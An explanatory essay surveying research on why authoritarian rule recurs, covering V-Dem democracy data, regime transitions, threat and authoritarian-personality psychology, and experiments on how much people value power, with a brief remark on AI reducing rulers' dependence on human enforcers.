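# Why authoritarian rule keeps returning: theories of domination and submission, and what they imply for AI and governance

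## Authoritarian rule and how often it returns

Authoritarian rule is government by people whom the governed can neither remove nor effectively check. It can take the form of a monarchy, a military junta, a one-party state, or an elected presidency in which the president no longer risks losing elections. Most people today live under some version of it. Dictatorships collapse and other dictatorships replace them, and some democracies lose their free press, then their independent courts, and finally their fair elections. Scholars still disagree about why authoritarian rule keeps returning, and much of the dispute is over whether the public brings it on itself or a few ambitious people impose it.

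### What the terms mean

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) defines a regime as the basic rules, formal and informal, that determine which interests are represented in the leadership group and whether those interests can constrain the ruler. Its example is Iran, which has had two regimes since 1925 and no democratic interlude. The first regime survived when the shah's son succeeded him, because only the leader changed. The second began in 1979, when clerics overthrew the monarchy and a different set of people began to rule by different rules.

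Autocratisation is a substantial decline in how democratic a political system is, whatever its starting point. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the latest annual survey from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg, applies the term to both Greece and Kuwait. Greece has lost its standing as a liberal democracy but is still a democracy, while Kuwait was already a closed autocracy when the Emir suspended the National Assembly indefinitely in 2024.

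Domination is power over others that they cannot effectively contest. A master who never interferes with his servants still dominates them if only his goodwill holds him back. Submission is willing deference to an authority. A follower who believes that the leader has a right to command is submitting, while a prisoner who obeys the guards because they carry weapons is only complying. Compliance and submission often look the same to an observer, which is one reason the argument has been so hard to settle.

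Two terms from economics help sort the theories. Demand is the public's wish for authoritarian rule, or its acceptance of it. Supply is the ambition and the means of those who would rule. The officers who seized power in Niger in 2023 supplied the ambition and the means, and a coup can succeed without much demand. Argentina is harder to interpret. V-Dem's democracy score for the country has fallen under President Javier Milei, yet Nord and colleagues note that he remains popular and that his coalition won the 2025 midterm elections. His voters may want fewer checks on him, or they may tolerate fewer checks because they want something else from him.

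### Wanting, tolerating and obeying

That ambiguity recurs throughout the subject because wanting, tolerating and merely obeying an unchecked ruler can all look like support. People who want an unchecked ruler would choose one over a constrained ruler if they had a free choice. People who tolerate one would prefer checks and balances but care more about prices, crime or keeping the other party out. People who merely obey may hate the ruler and still pay taxes, attend the rallies and keep quiet.

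Wanting, tolerating and obeying an authoritarian ruler each call for different evidence. Opinion surveys about strong leaders can measure the first two, though they may not separate them clearly, and they cannot show why people obey. Obedience is visible in any dictatorship, but it reveals little about what people would choose if they could safely refuse. A theory of why people obey a dictator therefore does not by itself explain why anyone would vote for one.

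Explanations of authoritarian rule need to distinguish the motives of three groups. Would-be rulers have to want unlimited power and see a way to get it. Enforcers, meaning the soldiers, police, officials and technicians who carry out a ruler's orders, have to keep obeying. The public has to join in, acquiesce or fail to resist. Two cases from Geddes and colleagues show how much can depend on the people around the ruler. After assassins killed President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, a member of Sadat's inner circle, took over and the regime continued. In Tunisia, after weeks of protest drove out Zine Ben Ali in January 2011, military and civilian elites who had supported him cooperated to move the country towards democracy.

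### How much of the world lives under it

V-Dem draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts and sorts states into four types. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but without enough freedom of expression, freedom of association or electoral fairness to make them a real contest. An electoral democracy meets those standards, and a liberal democracy also has civil liberties, equality before the law, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive. The two autocratic types match the definition of authoritarian rule given above closely but not perfectly, because the government of an electoral autocracy occasionally loses an election and leaves office.

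At the end of 2025 Nord and colleagues counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. The change over twenty years is large:

| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world population in autocracies | 50% | 74% |
| Share of world population in liberal democracies | 17% | 7% |
| Countries autocratising | 12 | 44 |
| Share of world population in autocratising countries | 9% | 41% |
| Countries democratising | 27 | 18 |

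Some countries are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that measurement error could put them on either side, and V-Dem's range for the number of autocracies is 84 to 105. The share of the world's population living in autocracies also depends heavily on how India is classified. V-Dem counts India, which has almost 1.5 billion people, as an electoral autocracy. If India were counted as a democracy, the share would fall from 74% to roughly 56%.

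How far democracy has declined depends on whether one counts people or countries. V-Dem scores liberal democracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Weighted by population, the world average has fallen 30% from its 2003 peak and is back at its 1978 level. The plain average across countries has fallen 10% from its 2012 peak, to its 1995 level. Nord and colleagues prefer the population measure because democracy is rule by the people, so it matters how many people enjoy it. Counting countries is arguably better for testing theories of why regimes change, since each country is a separate case. By that count, the world is still far more democratic than it was fifty years ago, when it had only 36 democracies.

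V-Dem counts a country as autocratising once its yearly falls of more than 0.01 on the electoral democracy index, which also runs from 0 to 1, add up to more than 0.1. This rule is cautious, and V-Dem often recognises an episode only some years after it began. The number of autocratising countries reached a record 50 in 2021 and has since fallen to 44, but countries can leave the list without becoming more democratic. Russia and Türkiye, for example, left because they had become stable autocracies.

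### What follows when a dictatorship falls

Geddes and colleagues identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people, and recorded how those that ended lost power and what replaced them. The regime fell along with its leader in only about 45% of leadership changes. More than half of the regimes that fell were followed by another autocracy, so fewer than one in four leadership changes led to democracy.

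Older datasets recorded only whether a country was democratic in a given year, so they missed many changes from one autocratic regime to another. The median unbroken stretch of undemocratic government lasted 28 years by one such measure, but the median autocratic regime lasted 14. Many apparently long dictatorships were several shorter ones in a row, especially in poorer countries under military officers or strongmen.

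The odds that democracy follows a dictatorship vary with the kind of regime and how it ends. Over the whole period, only military regimes, in which a group of officers governs together and can restrain its leader, gave way to democracy more often than to another autocracy. Personalist regimes, in which one man controls policy and appointments, gave way to democracy least often. Democracy followed in fewer than one in five cases when a coup, uprising, insurgency or foreign invasion ended the regime, but in nearly three-quarters of cases when the regime lost an election or its own insiders changed the rules. Geddes and colleagues do not claim that peaceful exits cause democracy. Countries where rulers can negotiate their departure may already have had the parties and professional armies that make democracy workable.

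Democratisation has become a more common outcome since the Cold War, so judging the present by the record before 1990 would be too pessimistic. But the results of the Arab Spring are discouraging. When Geddes and colleagues wrote, uprisings had ended four regimes, in Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen, and only Tunisia had democratised. V-Dem classified all four countries as autocracies at the end of 2025.

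### Waves, reversals and recoveries

In *The Third Wave*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington described democracy as spreading in waves, with a reverse wave after each of the first two. Dictatorships between the world wars undid much of the first wave, and coups in the 1960s and early 1970s undid part of the second. The third wave began with Portugal's Carnation Revolution in 1974. According to American Purpose's *Green Shoots Amid the Third Wave of Democratic Backsliding*, the share of countries that were democracies rose from under 30% to over 60% in the last quarter of the twentieth century.

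A third reversal is now under way. In V-Dem's data, the number of countries democratising at the same time peaked at 73 in 1992, and autocratising countries have outnumbered them since 2012. In an article summarised by Nord and colleagues, V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, judges the present reversal worse than that of the 1930s in length, scope and magnitude. But the analysis site Re: Russia reports that Lindberg also finds today's autocratisation much slower than that of the twentieth century, and typically less violent and less consolidated.

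None of this makes a return to authoritarian rule inevitable. In *How democracies prevail*, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021) distinguish between the start of a democratic decline and its continuation to breakdown. They find that democracies have been highly resistant to the start of a decline since 1900, though substantially less so since the end of the Cold War. In a policy brief for V-Dem, Nord and Lindberg (2025) report that 54% of democracies have had no backsliding since 1994. But of the 49 episodes of decline since 1994 whose outcome is known, 40 ended in the breakdown of democracy.

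Many of those countries return to democracy. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) call this a democratic turnaround, meaning a period of autocratisation closely followed by a period of democratisation. Nord and Lindberg calculate that democracy broke down and then recovered in 46% of the autocratisation episodes that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023.

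Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) studied countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back, and checked whether the restored level of democracy lasted five years. More than 80% of recoveries before 1994 lasted that long, but nearly 90% of those since then have not. Mali and Malawi, the only two countries whose recoveries since 1994 lasted five years, ceased to be democratic in the sixth.

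Bianchi and colleagues attribute the return of authoritarian rule partly to what the previous autocrat leaves behind. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 on a promise to limit its powers, but loyalists of his predecessor, Mahinda Rajapaksa, still staffed many of the institutions Sirisena meant to reform. Sirisena's own ambitions also undermined reform, and in 2018 he dismissed his prime minister and tried to install Rajapaksa in the post.

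The later figure rests on only about twenty cases, and five years is a demanding test for a country just out of a crisis. But the two sets of findings are compatible, since democracies that break down often recover, though in recent decades the recovery has seldom lasted. This pattern looks more like instability than a steady move towards dictatorship.

### What a theory has to explain

Any theory of why authoritarian rule keeps returning has to account for how varied authoritarian regimes are. V-Dem's list of closed autocracies includes communist Cuba and Vietnam, the Gulf monarchies, Afghanistan under the Taliban, and the juntas of Burkina Faso and Niger. These regimes share no single religion, region or economic doctrine. Culture alone is also a poor explanation. North and South Korea share a language and centuries of history, yet V-Dem classes the North as a closed autocracy and the South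 as a liberal democracy.

Theories that some people have a lasting disposition to dominate or to submit also do not explain timing by themselves. Human nature did not change between 1992, when democratisation peaked, and 2021, when autocratisation peaked, so something else must determine when any such disposition takes political effect. The end of the Cold War is one possible explanation. The number of one-party dictatorships fell by about half at that point, and Geddes and colleagues link the change to American and Soviet support for friendly dictators during the conflict.

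Nord and Lindberg cite Japan, Switzerland and Costa Rica as democracies without recent backsliding, and Costa Rica borders Nicaragua, one of the least democratic states in the world. A theory that predicts authoritarian rule wherever people are anxious or politicians are ambitious will therefore predict far too much of it.

There are four competing explanations for why authoritarian rule keeps returning. On the fear account, people who feel threatened or who have lost a sense of control seek out a strong authority and willingly submit to it. The dominance account concerns individuals who strive to stand above others, why so many people follow them, and when people resist. On the bargain account, people accept an unchecked ruler in exchange for something they value more than political rights, such as order, income or protection. On the fourth account, which doesn't require popular demand for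 authoritarian rule, a small, organised group takes power and keeps it because a divided majority cannot act together.

AI makes the question of why authoritarian rule returns more pressing, because it may change what people want from their rulers and what rulers need from them. If machines could do the work of soldiers, censors and clerks, or help a small group stage a coup, a ruler might depend much less on people's willingness to obey.

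## Submission as a response to fear and loss of control

Erich Fromm, a sociologist and psychoanalyst who left Germany after the Nazis took power, wrote the classic account of submission as a response to fear. In *Escape from Freedom* (1941) he asked why so many Germans had gladly given up the freedom an earlier generation had fought to win. He concluded that freedom can leave people feeling alone and powerless, and that submitting to a leader relieves the feeling.

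### Freedom as a burden

In Fromm's argument, as Newman (2024) reconstructs it in *Of course people can reject democracy*, children become aware as they grow up that they are separate from other people, and they feel small and insignificant. In good conditions they overcome this through love and productive work. Traditional societies also eased this feeling by giving each person a fixed place, which limited them but made them secure. Modern societies removed both the limits and the security. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2018), Fromm wrote that freedom has made modern man "isolated and, thereby, anxious and powerless". People cannot bear this for long, so they either move on to a fuller freedom or escape into a new dependence.

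Fromm described three ways of escaping. Some people try to destroy whatever makes them feel weak, some conform to those around them, and some attach themselves to a stronger power to feel strong. He called the last of these authoritarianism. He thought that rapid economic and social change, like Germany's between the wars, makes it attractive to many people at once, including people who are not especially neurotic.

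Fromm's theory can explain why people support authoritarian regimes enthusiastically, whereas coercion alone would produce only obedience. It can also explain why authoritarian movements surge at some times and not others, since the need for security may be constant while the conditions that frustrate it come and go. And it fits the great variety of authoritarian regimes, because a frightened person could find security in a party, a general or a church.

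The main weakness of Fromm's theory is that it is vague. Fromm drew on his clinical experience rather than on systematic research, and as Newman points out, he never specified what kind of disruption sets off the process. Newman lists nine European countries that had democratic governments after the First World War and were dictatorships by the late 1930s. But the Depression also hit Britain and the United States, which stayed democratic, and an observer in 1929 could not have used Fromm's theory to predict which countries would become dictatorships.

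It is also unclear which feeling makes people submit. Fromm emphasised isolation, while the psychologist Roy Baumeister has written about the strain of being constantly judged and held responsible for one's own life. Newman suggests that a one-party state could relieve that strain too, though he admits this is speculation. He also cites evidence that shame, rather than general anxiety or stress, accounts for the link between poverty and support for authoritarian leaders.

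### From the F-scale to RWA

In *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), Theodor Adorno, Else Frenkel-Brunswik, Daniel Levinson and Nevitt Sanford tried to measure the disposition that Fromm had described. Their questionnaire, the F-scale (F for fascism), was meant to identify people who would be receptive to fascist propaganda, whether or not they had joined a fascist movement. Tillier writes in *Authoritarianism* (2023) that the researchers worried Americans might also be vulnerable to such propaganda.

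The F-scale had a serious flaw in that agreeing with an item always counted as authoritarian. Some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, and they would score high even if they had no authoritarian leanings. The flaw also undermined comparisons with other questionnaires. If a measure of prejudice has the same flaw, these people will score high on both, and prejudice will seem to go with authoritarianism even if the two are unrelated.

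The Canadian psychologist Bob Altemeyer corrected this in his measure of right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) by balancing the items, so that on half of them disagreement counts as authoritarian. A typical reversed item praises young people for being prepared to defy authority. He also shortened the list of traits. The original syndrome had included rigidity, stereotypical thinking and cynicism, but as *The Dark Side of Ideology* (2025) explains, later researchers concentrated on three components:

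- *Submission* is deference to the authorities that society recognises.
- *Aggression* is hostility, with the authorities' approval, towards people who deviate or dissent.
- *Conventionalism* is adherence to the norms that those authorities endorse.

Altemeyer also dropped the psychoanalytic theory behind the F-scale. He thought people learn authoritarian attitudes from parents, peers and the wider society, much as they learn other attitudes. That made it easier to ask whether later events could change authoritarian attitudes.

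### Three models of how threat works

In the psychologist John Duckitt's dual-process model, two separate routes lead from a view of the world to a motive and then to a political attitude. People who see the world as dangerous want security, which leads them towards RWA. People who see it as a competitive jungle want to outdo others, which leads them towards social dominance orientation (SDO), the preference for hierarchy among groups. *An Overprotective Nose?* notes that RWA is also linked to low openness to experience and SDO to low agreeableness.

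The political scientist Karen Stenner describes an "authoritarian dynamic" in which some people have a lasting predisposition to value conformity over individual autonomy. Researchers often measure this predisposition by asking whether children should above all be obedient or independent. It may have little political effect while people share the same values and trust their leaders. When that unity seems to be breaking down, the predisposition becomes active, and people who have it turn against dissenters and minorities. On this model, a public quarrel over religion could do more to activate it than a rise in burglaries.

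*Authoritarian citizens and democratic models* (Rehus, 2026) found that across 22 European countries, people with stronger authoritarian predispositions were more likely to support some forms of democracy, including direct democracy, so having the predisposition is not the same as wanting a dictator.

Compensatory control theory, associated with the psychologist Aaron Kay, holds that people need to believe that events are not random. If they lose the sense that they control their own lives, they can restore their belief in an orderly world by relying on an outside authority, such as a government or a god. This can happen even when people face no danger, because the authority only has to appear to be in charge, not protect them from an enemy.

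The models predict different responses when a large factory closes in a town. Duckitt would expect the closure to make the world seem more competitive, and so to raise SDO more than RWA, unless residents also came to fear crime and disorder. Stenner would expect little change unless the closure set residents against each other over values or discredited their leaders. Compensatory control theory predicts that residents who feel they have lost control of their lives will turn to authority, even if nobody is in danger and the town remains united.

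The models can also be combined. *Dangerous Worldview and Perceived Sociopolitical Control* reports that economic hardship was associated with seeing the world as more dangerous and feeling less political control, and that both were associated with greater trust in an authoritarian leader. But the evidence was correlational, and one of the two samples had only 185 people.

### Does threat increase submission?

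*Experimentally induced changes in authoritarian submission as a response to threat* (Winter, Riordan and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the few experiments to measure the three components of authoritarianism separately. The researchers had already surveyed 1,430 adults in New Zealand during its strictest COVID-19 lockdown. People on the left and right had similar levels of submission, and submission fell once the danger had passed. Threat seemed to have increased submission, but following public health advice in a pandemic may simply be good sense. The people who felt most threatened may also have differed from the rest in some other way, which a survey cannot rule out.

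In the experiment, Winter and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 298. Each participant read a short text about new COVID-19 variants, terrorism or, in the neutral group, changing beliefs. The two threatening texts came with a collage of alarming headlines. Participants answered half of a 36-item questionnaire on authoritarianism before reading and the other half afterwards, so nobody saw the same question twice. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically and compared the change in each threatened group with the change in the neutral group.

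They report that submission rose after both threats, conventionalism rose only after the terrorism text, and aggression did not reliably rise after either. If this is right, fear can make people more willing to follow authority without making them more eager to punish dissenters. It would also support Duckitt's view that the three components can change independently.

The evidence is weaker than that summary suggests. The estimated rise in submission was about 0.1 on a scale with a standard deviation of roughly 1.5, which is very small. The finding also depends on the researchers' prior assumptions. They used a Bayesian analysis, which combines new data with earlier expectations, and took those expectations from the New Zealand research. They expected an effect of 0.10 on submission and only 0.05 on aggression and conventionalism. Without those informed priors, no effect on submission reaches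 the 95% probability that the researchers required:

| Probability of a rise, relative to the neutral text | Informed priors | Default priors |
|---|---|---|
| Submission after COVID-19 text | 99% | 86% |
| Submission after terrorism text | 98% | 90% |
| Aggression after COVID-19 text | 80% | 63% |
| Aggression after terrorism text | 94% | 87% |
| Conventionalism after COVID-19 text | 83% | 70% |
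| Conventionalism after terrorism text | 96% | 95% |

With default priors, only the rise in conventionalism after the terrorism text passes the test, so the new data alone give little reason to single out submission.

The COVID-19 text did not make participants more afraid of COVID-19, perhaps because they were already worried, so any change in submission is hard to attribute to fear. The average submission score of the group that read it fell slightly, and the rise appears only after the model adjusts for starting scores and other differences between the groups. The terrorism text did increase fear of terrorism. But the researchers measured attitudes only minutes after participants read the texts, and nobody knows whether an effect would have lasted until the next day, let alone until an election.

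By contrast, *COVID-19-related anxieties do not decrease support for liberal democracy* reports another experiment, run in Hungary and Romania in August 2021, when cases were low and there was more room to increase people's anxiety. The experiment made participants more worried and afraid, but it did not increase RWA, nationalism or hostility to outsiders. It used an overall measure of RWA, so it could have missed a small change in submission alone. Still, it shows that frightening people about a disease does not reliably make them more authoritarian.

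### Social breakdown and the loss of political control

The evidence is more encouraging for the idea that people turn to strong leaders when society seems to be falling apart. In *When lack of control leads to uncertainty*, Neerdaels, Teymoori and colleagues (2024) studied anomie, the perception that a society's leadership and social fabric are breaking down. They propose that anomie makes people feel they have no control over politics, which makes politics seem confusing and meaningless, and that people then turn to an authority that promises order.

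The researchers first tested this in a representative German survey of 1,504 people. They then ran three preregistered experiments with 846 Americans in total, which Dolan (2025) describes in *Perceived social breakdown fuels desire for authoritarian leaders, new psychology study shows*. In the first experiment, participants read about a future United States with declining morals and ineffective leaders, about a cohesive and well-governed one, or about architecture. Those who read about the decline felt more powerless and supported authoritarianism more. In the second, participants who imagined having no influence over the government found politics more uncertain than those who imagined having some. In the third, those who read a text meant to make politics seem uncertain became more favourable to a strong leader who might bypass democratic principles.

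Together these experiments support each link in the chain, and random assignment makes it unlikely that existing differences between participants explain the results. But the participants were responding to imaginary societies. Someone who reads about a country with useless leaders might reasonably conclude that it needs a stronger leader, without wanting a strongman in their own country. The German data came from 2006, and the indirect effect they showed was small.

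Troester writes in *How Voter Support for Authoritarianism Is Linked to Political Anomie* that people give up some freedom for the perceived benefits of stability and predictability. This resembles the bargain account, in which the ruler has to deliver something, such as safer streets. On the fear account, he may only need to make the world feel less confusing. A leader who fails to reduce crime should therefore lose support faster if the bargain account is right.

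The perception that society is breaking down doesn't always help authoritarian leaders. Aarhus University's *When society feels like it is crumbling, people may want bold change* describes research in the United States and Britain in which this perception increased support for drastic change, including wealth taxes, but also weakened that support through distrust. In PsyPost's *Study provides first evidence of a causal link between perceived moral division*, the researcher Crimston says that people who think the social fabric is failing may want an authoritarian to restore order, while people who think leadership is lacking may want a progressive to unite the country.

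### The pattern across 59 countries

Much of the research on threat and authoritarianism has relied on small Western samples. Conway (2026), in *Authoritarianism and Threat in 59 Nations*, tested the link using World Values Survey data from 84,677 people. People who reported more threat were more supportive of autocratic government, in Western countries and elsewhere, and on the left as well as the right. The link was stronger in the West and on the right.

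Conway's index of threat had more than 20 items, including hunger, crime, police intrusion, unemployment and war, as Dolan (2025) explains in *Fear predicts authoritarian attitudes across cultures, with conservatives most affected*. Conway measured support for autocracy with questions about government by a strong leader, by the army, and by experts without public input. The question about experts is the least convincing, since people might prefer specialists to politicians without wanting a dictatorship. But the measure has an advantage over RWA because its questions are about forms of government, not traditional morality.

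The size and range of the sample make it unlikely that the link is only Western, but they do not show that threat causes support for autocracy. People who already favour autocratic rule may be quicker to see danger, and a government that frightens its citizens may also teach them to admire strong leaders. Conway used a single wave of the survey, so he could not follow individuals as their circumstances changed.

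### Disposition or circumstances

Twin studies provide the main evidence that people inherit different tendencies to submit. Identical twins resemble each other more closely in right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) than fraternal twins do, and since identical twins share more of their genes, researchers infer that genes account for part of the difference between people. Events could still change the general level of authoritarianism, as the fear account requires. Height is highly heritable, yet better nutrition has made whole populations taller.

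Schnelle, Baier and colleagues (2021), in *Authoritarianism Beyond Disposition*, reviewed the research on circumstances and concluded that disposition and circumstances both matter. They cite a meta-analysis finding that scores on the right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) scale vary strongly with experimental manipulation and with the groups people belong to. They also report several studies in which people with low authoritarianism scores changed the most under threat. In one study of responses to terrorism, only the non-authoritarians became more willing to accept restrictions.

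This is a problem for the authoritarian dynamic, since Stenner expects the people with the strongest predisposition to react most. Schnelle and colleagues suggest that high scorers already see the world as dangerous, so a new threat changes their view little, whereas low scorers suddenly feel that they have lost control. Defenders of the dynamic can reply that high scorers may have little room left to rise on the scale, and that many of the studies used physical dangers such as terrorism, while Stenner is concerned with threats to shared norms.

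If threat most affects people who score low on authoritarianism, a leader who exploits a crisis can win over people who would normally oppose him, and a country with few committed authoritarians could be less safe than it looks. If it most affects high scorers, the number of people with the predisposition limits his potential following from the start.

Compensatory control theory has had mixed results. *Political change as group-based control* reports five studies on party preferences, in which people who felt a loss of personal control usually became less supportive of the parties that upheld the existing system, especially when they thought change was possible and would work. Supporters of the theory can reply that people may reject the old parties without rejecting authority, since a challenger may promise firmer control. But if the theory can explain both a turn to the government and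 a turn against it, its supporters need to specify in advance which will happen.

Dilling and colleagues (2025) found a similar complication in a representative survey of 2,522 people. Those who thought outside forces controlled their lives tended to be more authoritarian, as the theory predicts. But a strong sense of being in control also had an unexpected direct effect on authoritarianism, so feeling powerless cannot be the only route to an authoritarian attitude.

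Party loyalty also makes it harder to separate cause from effect. Researchers usually treat authoritarianism as a cause of political choices, but a party's supporters may also adopt the values its leaders express and report them in surveys. The New Zealand research measured submission under a Labour government, when obeying the authorities meant following Jacinda Ardern, and did not find the usual gap between left and right. The researchers attribute this to the pandemic, but left-wing respondents may also have found it easier to defer to a leader they had voted for. This problem affects experiments less than surveys, because random assignment spreads each party's supporters across the groups.

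### Whether fear favours the right

Psychologists have often argued that threat makes people more conservative. Brandt, Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues (2020), in *The Association Between Threat and Politics Depends on the Type of Threat*, tested this on 60,378 people in 56 countries and territories. They examined how six kinds of threat were related to five political beliefs. Of the 30 links tested, six were with right-wing beliefs, nine were with left-wing beliefs and 15 were not statistically significant. People worried about violence tended to be more conservative on cultural questions, and people suffering from poverty tended to be less accepting of inequality.

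The results also varied between countries. Americans who worried more about war and terrorism placed themselves further to the right, while Kazakhs who did so placed themselves further to the left. The researchers tested 26 national characteristics, including corruption, inequality and religious diversity, but few helped explain the differences.

Cassario and Brandt (2024), in *Testing Theories of Threat, Individual Difference, and Ideology*, studied actual events instead of reported worries. They followed 11,189 people in the Netherlands in surveys from 2007 to 2023, and checked whether their views moved to the right when unemployment, immigration or homicide rose, or during the pandemic. They also analysed repeated surveys of 9,040 Americans. In both countries they found minimal evidence of a shift to the right, and personality did little to predict who would shift. But the Netherlands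 is safe and prosperous, and changes in its national homicide rate may frighten very few people. Terrorism looks like an exception, since meta-analyses have found that Islamist attacks in Western democracies are associated with greater conservatism.

These findings show that fear does not always move people to the right. They are weaker evidence against the idea that fear makes people submit, because conservatism and submission are different. A person who fears poverty may want a larger welfare state, and might accept either an elected government or an unchecked ruler who promised one. Conway used the World Values Survey, as Brandt's team did, but could find a fairly general link with threat because he asked about autocracy rather than about left and right.

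Left-wing authoritarianism, a similar deference and aggression on behalf of a left-wing leader or movement, is harder to study because of how the field developed. *Clarifying the Structure and Nature of Left-wing Authoritarianism* (Costello, Bowes and colleagues, 2021) notes that the vast majority of research has focused on the right. Altemeyer used "right-wing" mainly to mean deference to established authorities, which could be communist. But questionnaire items about tradition and conventional morality can miss people who reject both and would still follow a revolutionary leader without question.

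Researchers who studied the Soviet Union and similar regimes found that people with high authoritarianism scores tended to support the communist government. Sceptics can object that these people may have been conformists who would have supported any government in power. Conway and colleagues (2023), in *Is the myth of left-wing authoritarianism itself a myth?*, therefore used a measure that does not depend on traditional values, asking 66,974 people in 54 countries about rule by a strong leader, experts or the army. Conway's later study of 59 countries used a similar measure and found that authoritarianism was linked to threat on both the left and the right, but more strongly on the right. He had long argued that left and right are psychologically alike, and he conceded that this difference counts against a pure version of that view, though he still thought the similarities were greater than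 the differences.

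## Seeking dominance, following dominant leaders and resisting them

Research on fear is mostly about followers, so it explains little about why anyone wants to rule them or why people who have submitted for years sometimes rebel. The dominance account is meant to explain both. In this account, some people want to dominate others, many more will follow such a person when their group is in conflict with another, and most people resent being dominated themselves. Authoritarian rule returns when the desire to dominate and the willingness to follow outweigh that resentment.

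### The love of domineering

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that slave labour cost more in the end than free labour, because slaves could own nothing and so had no reason to work harder than they had to. Yet slavery had existed in most of the world for most of history. Smith attributed this to pride, which makes people "love to domineer" and makes masters hate having to persuade those they consider inferior. He argued that they would therefore use slaves wherever the law allowed it and the work was profitable enough to cover the extra cost. He thought sugar and tobacco planters could afford this but corn farmers could not.

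Smith treated domination as something people buy. The wish to dominate may be constant, but how much domination a society has depends on its price and on the law. His premise is open to dispute. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued that slave plantations in the American South were efficient and highly profitable. If they were right, greed could explain the planters' behaviour without any love of domineering.

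The psychologists Jim Sidanius and Felicia Pratto developed social dominance theory in the 1990s to explain hierarchy among groups. They observed that societies with an economic surplus place adults above children, men above women, and some ethnic, religious or economic groups above others. Discrimination keeps these hierarchies in place, and so do beliefs that justify them, such as the belief that poor people are lazy. People at the bottom may hold such beliefs too, which makes the hierarchy easier to maintain.

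The scale for social dominance orientation (SDO) measures how much a person favours such hierarchies. Agreeing that "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups" raises a person's score, and agreeing that all groups should be given an equal chance lowers it. Most people score low. Laustsen, Sheng and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,008 people in 25 countries for *Cross-cultural evidence that intergroup conflict heightens preferences for dominant leaders* and found an average of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, although their participants were mostly young and well educated.

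SDO measures how much someone favors some groups ranking above others, not personal ambition. A sergeant with no wish to become a general could score high because he thinks his nation should rule others. Researchers have had to study whether people want power for themselves by observing what those people give up for it.

### What people will pay for power

Power usually brings money, status or security, so a person who seeks it may only want these benefits. Economists have designed experiments that remove the benefits and measure how much people still want power.

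In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) let one participant either keep the right to make a decision affecting two people's earnings or hand that right to the other person. They found the minimum terms on which each participant would give up control. They then asked the same participants to value the possible earnings from keeping control and from giving it up as ordinary lotteries, with nobody in charge. Most had been willing to give up control only for a lottery they valued more than the one they would have kept, so they must have valued the right to decide in itself.

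But someone who keeps control may only want to avoid being at another person's mercy. Bartling and colleagues acknowledged that their design could not distinguish this motive from a wish to affect the other person. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) tried to separate the two motives in France and Japan, but neither seemed to explain the value people placed on control.

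Pikulina and Tergiman (2019), in *Preferences for Power*, designed a game in which players could buy only power over another person. In the game, 288 students at Pennsylvania State University made decisions as player A, each paired with an anonymous player B. By default, both players received $12.30. In each round, A could instead pay a price that ranged up to $2 for the right to set B's payment anywhere from nothing to $16.30.

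A student might also pay out of kindness, to give B more, or out of spite. So in the second part of the game, A chose between two fixed results, the one A had paid for earlier and the equal split. Students who cared how much B received should pay for the same result again, while those who had enjoyed deciding should take the equal split and keep their money, because paying no longer gave them any extra power.

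About 28% of the students behaved in this second way. In total, 36% valued power, including those who also cared about B's payment, while 47% only maximised their own earnings. The students who cared only about power gave up more than 10% of their potential earnings to get it, and the payments they chose for B covered almost the whole range. Of the students who cared about B's payment, 94% always gave the maximum.

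In variations on the game, almost nobody paid for power alone when the recipient was a charity, or when paying meant that a computer would pick B's payment at random. The power-seekers seem to have wanted to decide what happened to another person, and to do it themselves.

*Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) extended the question beyond American students to 1,800 adults in the United States, Mexico, Britain, Germany, Poland and Portugal. Each participant first chose repeatedly between an equal and an unequal division of money between two strangers, until the researchers found two divisions that the participant liked equally. Participants then said how much they would pay to choose between those two divisions for a new pair of strangers, instead of leaving the choice to someone else. Because they liked both divisions equally and chose in private, paying could bring them neither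 a better outcome nor prestige.

Of the 1,514 people for whom the method worked, 41.4% paid to keep the choice, 39.8% would pay nothing either way, and 18.8% paid to avoid it. Those who wanted the power gave up an average of 8.2% of the money they had been given for that part of the experiment. People who paid more scored higher on SDO, put less weight on equality, and were more likely to approve of government by a strong leader or the army. These links remained after the researchers allowed for income, education and personality.

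In both experiments, power is cheap and safe. The strangers cannot refuse, complain or retaliate, and a participant who gives up a pound to decide the strangers' pay risks far less than an officer who could be executed for joining a coup. Some participants may also have paid because deciding was more interesting than watching.

Still, a dictatorship needs very few people at the top. If 40% of a country's ten million adults value power for its own sake, and only one in a thousand of those would take serious risks to get it, the country has 4,000 potential dictators. Democracies therefore probably survive for some reason other than a shortage of ambitious people.

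### Dominance and prestige

Would-be rulers also need followers. Evolutionary psychologists distinguish between dominance, in which people gain rank because others fear their force or threats of punishment, and prestige, in which people gain rank because others freely defer to their skill or generosity. Many primate species have dominance hierarchies, while prestige seems to be largely human. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed in 2001 that prestige evolved because people who deferred to a skilled hunter or healer got the chance to learn from him.

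It is harder to explain why people follow dominant leaders than prestigious ones, since a dominant leader could turn on his followers. People may follow him because he can hurt the group's enemies, or because he can punish members who leave the fighting to others. If so, people should want dominant leaders more during conflicts, and Laustsen and colleagues note that some Native American peoples, including the Navajo, had different leaders for war and for peace.

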